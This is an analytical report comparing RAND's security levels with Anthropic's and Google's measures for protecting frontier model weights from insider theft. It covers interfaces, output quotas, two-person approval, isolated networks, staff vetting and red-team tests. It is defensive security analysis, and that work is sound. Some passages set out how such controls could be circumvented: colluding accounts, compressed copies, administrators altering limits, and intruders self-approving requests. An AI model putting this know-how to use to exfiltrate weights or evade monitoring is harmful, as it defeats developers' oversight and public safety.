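Technical limits restrict what an engineer can take once she has access to the weights. A background check happens before she gets that access, and an alarm may go off only after she has started copying. The limits apply to everyone who works with the weights, so the developer does not need to know which employees are dishonest. RAND introduces the most important limits at SL3, the first of its security levels meant to stop insiders.

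SL3 starts by reducing the number of copies. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to another server for an experiment if the copy meets the same security rules. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one for training, one for research and one for the public service, and staff cannot simply add another. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys do not run less secure applications. A thief would target the least protected copy, so one forgotten copy could defeat these controls.

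SL3 also removes direct read access to the weights, even for authorised users, because anyone who can read the file can easily copy it. These users instead work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, which RAND calls an interface. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) give full access to the weights, so a developer at SL3 would have to replace or adapt those tools.

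### Three permitted interfaces

RAND suggests three kinds of interface and leaves the security team free to reject any of them or add others.

The narrowest form of access consists of functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse. For the public service, a function could accept text and return only the model's answer, or the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Researchers who train the model further could use two more functions, neither of which returns the weights. One runs numerical inputs through the model and returns the results from its last layer. The other works backwards, taking the desired direction of change at the last layer and returning the corresponding change at the input.

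Reviewing such functions is difficult because a thief can call them millions of times. A short program can collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one, even though that function looks harmless. RAND gives a less obvious example, in which engineers may choose any loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. An engineer could, for instance, write one whose result reveals one of the weights.

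With the second interface, authorised users can run any code on a secure server that holds the weights, but the server sends back only a small amount of data. This suits researchers whose experiments are too varied for anyone to review in advance. An engineer can write a program that reads every weight, but copying them all out would take her a very long time.

The third interface is an isolated network. Engineers may run any code and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring storage devices into or out of the room. Engineers can leave only with what they remember or have on paper, and 100 gigabytes would fill about 33 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. RAND considers this interface promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expects it to be expensive and hard to scale. It also warns that ensuring nobody carries a digital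 device may become harder.

RAND limits how many people may have each of the riskier kinds of access.

| What the person may do | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights and receive a limited amount of output | 100 |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 |

RAND does not specify whether one person can belong to several groups, so a developer that filled every place could have between 100 and 170 people with such access. Each of them must have a concrete need for it and renew their permission periodically. There is no maximum number of users for the reviewed functions, but only trusted researchers may use them for further training.

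The 20 people who can make copies need approval to do so. If the developer needs a full copy for a new data centre, for example, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They also agree on the number of copies beforehand, and the new copies remain under the same access controls.

### What a gigabyte a month adds up to

As one way to limit output, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month to use as they wish. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND also suggests a fixed limit on the number of accounts with a quota, such as 50. Working together, all 50 account holders could take 50 GB a month and have the whole model in 20 months.

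A thief may not need the full terabyte. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so a thief could shrink a model stored at 16 bits per weight to 250 GB. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are active at a time, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these savings would reduce the theft to about 63 GB. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the model, and preferably to allow for an even greater reduction. At a tenth of the size, one person would need about eight years to take the copy, and 50 colluding accounts would need two months.

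Theft would take much longer than this under RAND's other suggestion, which is to keep total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is less than 10 GB. One researcher using the full monthly quota could take 12 GB a year, and 50 could take 600 GB, or 60 percent of the model. The quota for 50 people would stay below 1 percent only if the model were larger than 60 TB. RAND advises calculating the limit from the size of a useful copy, which makes it stricter still. Everyone together could then take less than 1 GB a year, and one researcher could use that up in a month.

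RAND's hourly example is closer to the percentage. It describes a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year. This is about 111 bytes (almost 900 bits) a second, yet RAND explains that researchers "cannot read more than about 100 bits per second". RAND may have meant bytes. If it did mean bits, the server would return about nine times as much as a researcher could read. Either way, a developer should calculate its own limit, because confusing bits with bytes changes the result by a factor of eight.

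RAND argues that a long delay makes theft less useful as well as less feasible. A rival company would gain little from a model that took eight years to steal, since much better ones would be available by then. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon when the theft began could still do so eight years later. The delay therefore protects the developer's commercial advantage better than it protects the public, unless the developer uses the time to find the thief.

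Output limits also work less well for small models. RAND warns that they may become unworkable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If a 100 GB model had a useful copy of 10 GB, 50 accounts with the same quota would need only six days to extract that copy.

### Why changes need a second person

An engineer could get around the output limit by changing the software that enforces it. At SL3, RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, a rule known as multiparty authorization. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for example by using a button that forces a change through or by editing the files directly.

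RAND adds a requirement that security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead, which may cause significant delays. These actions include gaining access to the weights, rather than just querying the model, and editing the interface code. The review is useful because colleagues on the same team may get into the habit of approving each other's changes, especially near a deadline. Security staff are more likely to ask why a researcher needs a higher output limit.

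RAND's two-person rule at SL3 covers changes to sensitive code, and full copies of the weights also need several people's approval. The rule does not explicitly require a colleague to approve each experiment a researcher runs through a permitted interface. Much of the protection for these experiments comes from the output limit, which restricts how much a researcher working alone can take.

### Hardware limits and isolation at SL4 and SL5

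SL3 relies heavily on software, which a skilled attacker or an insider with the right permissions may be able to change. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The developer keeps the weights in a protected setup, which may be a single machine or a whole data centre, and physically limits the data leaving it, for example by using cables with limited capacity. This limit covers every continuous connection out of the setup, whereas the SL3 limit covers only some interfaces. RAND suggests limiting total output to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately.

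The following table applies RAND's example limits to a 1 TB model and assumes that a thief uses the entire allowance.

| Limit | Maximum output per year | Time for the full model | Time for a copy a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 GB a month, one person | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL3: 400 KB an hour, one server | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
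| SL3: 1 percent a year in total | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5 percent a year through all connections | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The output limits do not get stricter from level to level, because the higher levels add other obstacles. SL4 allows more output than the 1 percent suggested at SL3, but an engineer cannot raise the limit by editing a file. SL5 appears to allow even more, but several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare. Any storage device that leaves must hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 10 GB per device, so a thief would have to get ten devices past the reviewers to take a copy a tenth of the original size.

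RAND also includes confidential computing at SL4. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which creates the key and never releases it. This part runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and that code may output only the model's response. An engineer with full control of the rest of the machine should therefore be unable to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique is important, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks on the chips.

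SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the interface code and its approval. RAND has in mind an intruder who controls several employees' devices and uses one to propose a malicious change overnight and another to approve it. The delay gives other employees time to notice and block the change. It works the same way against two engineers who agree to steal the weights together.

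RAND recommends testing the isolation with software, placed inside the protected setup, that tries to copy itself out and contact a computer on the internet. It also recommends having a team start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get information out. These tests cover routes that an authorised insider might use, unlike a test that starts outside the company's network.

SL5 allows two ways of storing the weights. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects to hold the training environment and at least the part of the research that needs direct access. The other is a specialised version of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret without revealing it. It would let people query the model or train it further but would have no function that outputs the weights. RAND thinks this would be far more robust than its other approaches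 because even a group of insiders could use only the functions built into the device. However, RAND knew of no existing version and left open how to move weights between devices during training.

At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, whatever their rank. External connections to the isolated network are allowed only for uses critical to the public service, and people do everything else locally and in person. Lost keys cannot be recovered, so an insider cannot get one by pretending to have lost it, but a genuine loss could make the data permanently unreadable.

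### The dispute over headcount and output

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer could not secure the weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's maximum of 20 people for making copies is close to the stricter view, but its maximum of 100 for running code is much higher.

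RAND argues that better interfaces make this disagreement less important. If each person can take only 12 GB a year, adding ten people creates less risk than giving one more person direct read access. But the number of people still matters if an attacker can combine their quotas, so the limit on total output has to stay fixed as the company grows, leaving less for each researcher.

Experts disagreed more sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. How much the limits disrupt work depends largely on what the researchers do. A graph of a training run takes up only kilobytes, but a detailed record of a model's internal activity can be larger than the model. A researcher can analyse such a record on the secure server and export only the results if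 the server has the tools she needs.

The public service is harder to limit because its purpose is to send out data. For a 1 TB model, SL4's limit of 5 percent a year comes to about 1,600 bytes a second, or very roughly 270 English words. This may be enough for a one-server protected setup but not for a data centre with thousands of simultaneous users. A developer could divide the data centre into many small setups, each with its own limit. But someone who controlled 20 of them could take a different 5 percent of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

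Isolation may also restrict where a developer can offer its model. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 requirements, though a more specialised service might. At a minimum, the developer's machines would need a separate room. This would considerably change how Anthropic offers Claude through cloud providers.

### Anthropic's controls

By the time Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had put "preliminary" limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. It did not publish a figure. Anthropic regarded these limits as experimental, whereas most of its other controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations. Because of the limits, the company had already had to work out how data left its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

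Anthropic expects the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to take the weights before the company noticed. Most of RAND's examples would slow the theft further, so that a lone thief would need years. A company that could reliably detect a theft within a week could protect a useful copy of 100 GB by keeping the output below about 165 KB a second, roughly 1,500 times RAND's example of 400 KB an hour. This kind of limit interferes much less with research, but it depends on the company noticing the theft. An insider who knows what normal traffic looks like could take less each day to avoid setting off an alarm.

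Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic reported in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* that it was already introducing two-party controls, almost two years before it activated ASL-3.

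Anthropic has a second person decide whether a colleague may have access, whereas RAND's approach at SL3 focuses on what anyone with access can do. If the approver is deceived, Anthropic has to rely on its other controls, including the egress limits, to stop the colleague from copying the weights. If a company limited output but let one person change the limit, that person could raise it and copy the weights. The two approaches work best together, and RAND's benchmark combines output limits with approval for changes and copies.

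Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that holds model weights and security infrastructure, and uses Claude to help review routine changes. RAND is stricter and requires two people to approve every update to sensitive code. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It did not say whether any affected its two-party control, but a single exception to that control could let an engineer obtain the weights without a colleague's approval.

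The ASL-3 standard requires strong access controls around sensitive assets and lists measures that Anthropic "expects" them to include, such as minimising and monitoring access to the weights. It also refers to RAND's report as guidance to follow "where appropriate". The standard itself does not require egress limits or two-party control, so Anthropic could have met it with other measures. Anthropic has since promised to keep its protections at least as strong, but warns in its current Frontier Safety Roadmap that it cannot guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

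The company has also experimented with the kind of isolation that RAND recommends at higher levels. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, 2026, it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its teams would lose, though it had put other work ahead of matching physical security. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun to introduce some of the controls they need. This suggests that the company has become more optimistic about isolation, though it does not amount to a promise that all its researchers will work on an isolated network.

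Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing at every stage of developing a model, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap. This was one of several candidate projects in February 2026, but in April the company chose the isolated research environment and a method for checking that answers come from a particular set of weights. The checking method is meant to counter tampering with a model and would not directly prevent an engineer from copying one.

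### What Google leaves open

Google sets no output limit and no maximum number of people with access. Its security level 3 "may include" measures to prevent unilateral access and data exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) and to harden its infrastructure. Preventing unilateral access has the same purpose as a two-person rule, but Google does not specify whether this applies to reading the weights, changing the code or both. Elsewhere, Google mentions hardening the interfaces to unreleased models, which is close to RAND's idea of a permitted interface, but it does not describe what those interfaces would allow.

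The three documents also differ in how far they commit anyone to these measures.

| | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Google's Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the measures | Examples for information, binding on nobody | Access controls required, with their contents only "expected" | Examples for a recommended level |
| Stopping one person from acting alone | Two people approve changes to sensitive code, and several approve full copies | A second person approves access to weights | Measures to prevent unilateral access |
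| Limiting output | Less than 1 percent of the weights a year, as an example | Preliminary limits, with no published figure | Measures to prevent data exfiltration, with no figure |
| Limiting the number of people | 100, 50 or 20, depending on the access | Access kept to a minimum, with no published maximum | No maximum |

RAND is the most precise of the three. Anthropic reports controls it has introduced, but an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Google's goal could produce protection as strong as RAND's or much weaker. Google does not recommend Level 3 for models that could help people build weapons.

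### An intruder in an engineer's account

RAND claims that measures against insiders also work against impostors. For example, an intruder who takes over the laptop of an engineer with permission to run code on the weights faces the same output limit as the engineer, because the server counts the data regardless of who requested it. The ban on reading the weights directly is equally effective against both. Having fewer authorised people also leaves the intruder fewer accounts to choose from.

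An isolated network protects even better against the intruder than against the engineer. The engineer can walk into the room and use the computers, but the intruder cannot reach them from another country and would have to send someone in person or persuade an employee to help.

A two-person rule may work less well against an intruder than against a dishonest engineer. The engineer has to deceive a colleague or recruit one, and a colleague who refuses may report her. An intruder who controls two employees' laptops can make the request from one and approve it from the other. A physical security key makes this harder because someone usually has to touch it, though the intruder could wait until an employee logs in and then use her session. RAND's 24-hour delay addresses this problem, but only at SL4.

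The output limit is also weaker against an intruder who takes over many accounts. An intruder who controls the company's login system could use all 50 engineers' accounts without their knowledge, so the theft could take the 20 months in the worked example even though 50 engineers are unlikely to agree to steal a model together. A limit on total output protects against this much better than a limit on each person.

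RAND's claim therefore holds for someone who acts through an employee's account, but outsiders have other ways to obtain a model. They may exploit an unknown flaw in the server and read the weights from its memory without triggering a request for a colleague's approval. An output limit can still slow them down if a separate device enforces it. They may also steal the disks, and encryption and guards matter more against this than any network limit. Or they may train an imitation on the model's public answers. RAND recommends separate measures against this at SL3, such as limiting how fast each customer can query the model and blocking suspicious query patterns.

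### Administrators who can change the limits

All these controls depend on the people who maintain them. An administrator of the login system might create a second account and use it to approve his own request. Another administrator might raise the output limit for an hour, copy the weights and restore the old setting. Neither needs research access to the weights, so counting the researchers who have it would not show how much they could take. They might not count as "sophisticated" insiders under Anthropic's access-based definition.

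RAND covers some of these cases by treating any code or configuration file that affects security as sensitive. At SL3, the administrator would therefore need approval and a security review before changing the output limit. The company also keeps a protected reference copy of its security software and frequently compares it with the versions in use. This could reveal an unauthorised change, unless the administrator restored the old version before the next check.

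The two independent layers of security at SL3 are not really independent if the same administrator can turn off both. A company could have separate teams manage them, so that no one can both create accounts and change the output limit. It would also have to check who can restore the systems from a backup, because that person may be able to replace the settings of both.

SL4 moves the limits into hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, so an administrator cannot raise them by typing a command. A technician could still replace the cable, so RAND also requires guards and further approval before any one or two people can reach the machines. At SL4, the monitoring logs also go to a system where nobody can edit them. At SL5, staff inspect the equipment on the isolated network frequently, for example every week, partly to look for replaced cables.

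## Vetting, monitoring and testing of staff

Every technical limit depends on people who could change it, so a developer also has to decide whom to trust and how to detect misplaced trust. RAND recommends personnel measures at each of its five security levels, from password training at SL1 to bodyguards at SL5.

| Level | Training and reporting | Vetting, monitoring and protection | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
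| SL1 | Basic security training for new employees | No vetting | Internal security review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Regular training for everyone, including how to report suspicious activity | Monitoring software on every device before it joins the internal network | Fake phishing emails to staff, and a penetration test by an outside company |
| SL3 | How to recognise an approach by a recruiter, and a channel for reporting any security risk | Background checks for everyone, repeated screening for people with sensitive access, and staff awareness of monitoring | Attacks by an outside team that has an employee's login details |
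| SL4 | Instructions for reporting illegitimate access, if necessary outside the company | A two-tier insider threat programme and vetting of investors | Occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Nothing new | Guards and counterintelligence support for key people | No new test of staff |

The training at SL1 and SL2 is for honest employees who might make a mistake, and an engineer who has already decided to steal the weights can pass all of it. New staff learn about passwords, remote working and logging in with a second factor. At SL2, everyone also learns how impostors operate and why they should never plug an unknown cable or USB device into a work computer. The security team then sends out test phishing emails and gives more training to anyone who falls for them.

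SL2 also requires that employees be able to report a lost or stolen laptop easily and without blame, so that the company can disable it remotely. An employee who expects punishment may spend a day looking for the laptop before reporting it, while a thief is using it. Fear of punishment matters even more when the employee has something worse to report.

### The insider threat programme at SL3

RAND models the SL3 programme on two US government guides, one from the cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the National Insider Threat Task Force. The company checks every employee's background. People with access to the weights "or any sensitive systems" also go through extensive screening every six months. That wording includes administrators who can change an output limit but have no research access to the weights. RAND doesn't specify what the screening should cover, but it might look for new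 debts or undisclosed outside work.

The programme also teaches employees what counts as suspicious behaviour in colleagues and whom to tell. In support, RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of cases from 1985 to 2017. In almost 40 percent of the cases where an employee was convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest.

This figure is a good reason to give colleagues somewhere to report their worries, but it doesn't show that such reports would identify a thief, because it covers only employees who were caught and convicted and leaves out honest employees who also worried their colleagues. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft, and colleagues have a 40 percent chance of noticing. If 1 percent of the honest employees also cause concern that year, the company can expect about 20 reports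 about honest people and 0.4 about the thief. A report can therefore justify a closer look at someone's activity, but not much more.

To deter theft, the company may also warn employees that it will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files or systems, including through negligence. RAND says that having employees sign a statement about this seems to improve awareness and compliance. Staff also know that the company monitors their interactions with the weights. Software checks for anomalies, such as a sudden increase in outgoing data, and people review a sample of the interactions.

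RAND expects this knowledge to deter disloyal employees. The deterrent should work best on an engineer who wants to sell the weights quietly and keep his job, because he has the most to lose if he is identified from the logs. An engineer who plans to leave the country on the evening of the theft has less to fear. One who publishes the weights out of conviction may even want people to know he did it.

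The company can also set traps, known as honeypots. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the files. Most employees don't know where the traps are. RAND acknowledges that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. They seem most useful against an employee without access who is searching the network for a copy, since an engineer who works with the real weights every day has no reason to open a fake.

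### Stricter programmes at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, RAND recommends that anyone who can use internal resources such as the network or the code be covered by a programme at least as strong as the US National Insider Threat Policy, which applies to the handling of classified data. For people with direct access to the weights, it recommends the equivalent of the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This would include some monitoring of the employees themselves and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies.

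Support from a counterintelligence agency could matter a great deal against a planted agent. A company can confirm that a candidate's degree is genuine and that he has no criminal record, but a state can choose an agent for whom both are true. The agency might know that one of his referees works for a foreign intelligence service.

SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests. RAND doesn't describe one, but a tester might pose as a recruiter and offer an employee money for an internal document. It is unclear how well such tests predict who will steal, but RAND recommends them because at least some forms have been shown to deter misconduct. An employee who can't tell a real bribe from a test has a reason to refuse and report both. The tests may damage trust between a company and its staff, and they do little for someone under threat, since an employer can't reasonably simulate a threat to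 an employee's family.

RAND recommends several monitoring systems at SL4 that most employees cannot see, with no code or documentation available to them. Knowing that monitoring exists is enough to deter a thief, but details such as the threshold for an alarm would help him avoid detection. The people who run the hidden systems still know these details, so they need particularly careful vetting.

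An investor who wants the weights could pressure the company's managers, who could then tell a loyal engineer to provide a copy. Screening the engineer would reveal nothing wrong, so at SL4 the company vets investors and other people in positions of influence. RAND suggests using US defence guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence to decide which relationships to examine.

At SL3, reports of security risks go to the company's leadership, which helps little if a leader is behind the theft. At SL4, employees therefore receive instructions for going outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

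At SL5, senior officials and everyone who handles sensitive material receive counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as guards, to make them harder to threaten or extort. This protection comes late, because RAND's experts considered extortion quite feasible for the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop. Cost is a likely reason, since guarding dozens of researchers around the clock is expensive. RAND doesn't mention protecting relatives, whom a foreign state may find much easier to reach than the researchers.

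### Matching measures to insiders

RAND rarely specifies which kind of insider a measure is for. The last two columns below are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | First level | Most useful against | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing drills | SL2 | An employee whom an outsider deceives | Anyone who steals knowingly |
| Background checks | SL3 | A candidate with a false history or a record of theft | A grievance that develops after hiring, or an agent with a genuine clean record |
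| Screening every six months | SL3 | An employee whose debts or outside ties have changed | A thief who acts between two screenings |
| Awareness of monitoring | SL3 | A rogue insider who expects the logs to identify him | Someone who plans to flee, or who fears a recruiter more than the company |
| Reporting channel | SL3 | Recruitment in its early stages | An employee who wants to help the recruiter |
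| Integrity tests | SL4 | An employee who might accept a bribe | An employee under threat, or one who acts without an offer |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Pressure on the company as a whole | An employee who acts alone |
| Personal protection | SL5 | Threats against employees | Bribery, and employees who volunteer |

No measure in the table deals well with an engineer who turns against the company after joining and tells nobody. If he turns at a random time, the next screening is three months away on average, and he may well hide his resentment during it. Technical limits therefore matter most against him. Without any limit, he could take a whole one-terabyte model long before the screening, but an allowance of 1 GB a month, as in RAND's example for SL3, would restrict him to 3 GB in those three months.

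A coerced employee is a different problem, because she may want the company to find out. Training can help her recognise an approach before she does anything wrong, and the reporting channel lets her tell the company about it. But if she has already given the recruiter a minor document, the company's promise to prosecute gives her a reason to keep quiet, and the recruiter can use that threat to demand more. RAND recommends blameless reporting for lost devices but no equivalent for blackmail. A developer could promise leniency to employees who come forward early, though it would have to word the promise carefully so that thieves couldn't use it to avoid punishment.

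### Anthropic's and Google's requirements

Anthropic put its main requirements for staff in ASL-2, the older standard on which it built ASL-3. Under ASL-2, all employees must take regular security training, and an "insider risk program should tie access to job roles". ASL-2 is meant for opportunistic attackers, whereas RAND introduces an insider risk programme at SL3. But the two programmes have little in common, because tying access to job roles is close to RAND's principle of least privilege, which belongs to SL1. Neither of Anthropic's standards mentions background checks, repeated screening or a way to report a colleague, so the company could have met the wording of both without these measures, though it may use them all anyway.

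The ASL-3 standard adds more about monitoring and resources than about staff. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it logged security events centrally, used automated alerts for suspicious activity and had set up honeypots. It expected the standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security, and the actual figure was 5.2 percent. RAND's similar benchmark for SL3 is at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger. But Anthropic also counts "security-adjacent" roles, so its security team may have been below 5 percent by RAND's definition.

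Google does almost the reverse, since its examples for Security Level 2+ cover vetting and dedicated insider risk teams but not training. Google pairs background checks with identity verification, which makes the checks more useful because an applicant using a stolen name would otherwise have someone else's background checked. RAND recommends checking every employee and repeating the screening for those with sensitive access. Google doesn't mention repeat screening, so the checks it describes might miss an engineer whose circumstances change after hiring.

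Unlike separate checks, a dedicated team can connect a colleague's report with a strange download and a recent pay dispute, none of which would mean much alone. Google doesn't say how large such a team should be or what information it may use. Another of its examples for Level 2+, a 24-hour incident response team, already appears in RAND's benchmark for SL2, which Google did not adopt.

| | RAND | Anthropic | Google |
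|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Example from SL1 | Required by ASL-2 | Not among its examples |
| Background checks | Example at SL3, for everyone | In neither standard | A baseline control, and an example at Level 2+ for people with sensitive access |
| Insider programme or team | Example at SL3, stricter at SL4 | A programme that "should" link access to jobs | Example at Level 2+ |
| Audits and tests | Examples at every level | Plans for audits required, with their contents only "expected" | Penetration tests and other assessments |
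| Independent checks | Does not apply | General security certificates and a review of the initial ASL-3 design | None reported in the framework |

The independent checks on Anthropic deserve some credit. The company holds four certificates or attestations that required outside audits, including one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Outside auditors also reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, though Anthropic didn't list them. For later audits, it expected outsiders to examine its assessment of the threats, test whether a sample of the controls worked in practice, and attack its systems.

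These checks do not establish whether Anthropic could stop a dishonest engineer from stealing the weights. The certificates cover security management in general. An audit against ASL-3 could find that the company fully met the standard even if an engineer with access to the weights could steal them, because the standard excludes such engineers from the threats it covers. To assess that risk, an auditor would have to look beyond whether Anthropic complied with its own policy.

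The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about staff than either company is. Its security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources, and includes accidental leaks. The people range from disgruntled employees to senior management. Developers that sign the code agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control this access, which would include many administrators. They also agree to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and to test the integrity of personnel periodically. RAND does not include integrity tests until SL4, although the code describes its non-state outside attackers in almost the same terms as RAND's OC3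 syndicates. The code is less strict about outside security reviews, which it requires only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. Signing is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public.

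### Tests with a simulated insider

At SL3, RAND recommends giving a well-funded outside team an employee's login details and asking it to steal the weights. The team also sees the security system's design and code, and can request any further access that would help it test another part. It tests each independent layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer does. In a separate exercise, the security team makes suspicious approaches to employees and checks whether they report them.

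Neither Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections nor Google's 2026 framework includes results from a test against a simulated insider. Anthropic used mock attacks to find gaps in its controls and has outside experts attack its systems regularly. The company doesn't say whether any attacker started with an employee's account, how many attempts succeeded or what it changed afterwards. Google's penetration tests, and the mock attacks it suggests for Level 2+, might involve a stolen employee account, but Google doesn't mention testing what a dishonest employee could do.

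A company has good reason to keep the details of its tests secret, because a description of a successful attack could help a real thief. It could still publish what access the testers had, how many attempts they made and how many it detected before the weights left the company. Readers could then tell whether a test began with a receptionist's account or with that of an engineer who works on the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers the receptionist but excludes the engineer.

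Stopping all ten attempts in a test would be encouraging but would not rule out a serious weakness. If an insider could beat the controls one time in four, the company would still stop ten independent attempts in a row about 6 percent of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.06).

An outside tester may also lack an engineer's friendships with colleagues, even when she has his password and permissions. A colleague who would question a stranger's request for access to the weights might approve the same request from someone he has worked with for three years. A more realistic test would have the engineer make the request himself, giving a false reason, without warning the colleague who has to approve it.
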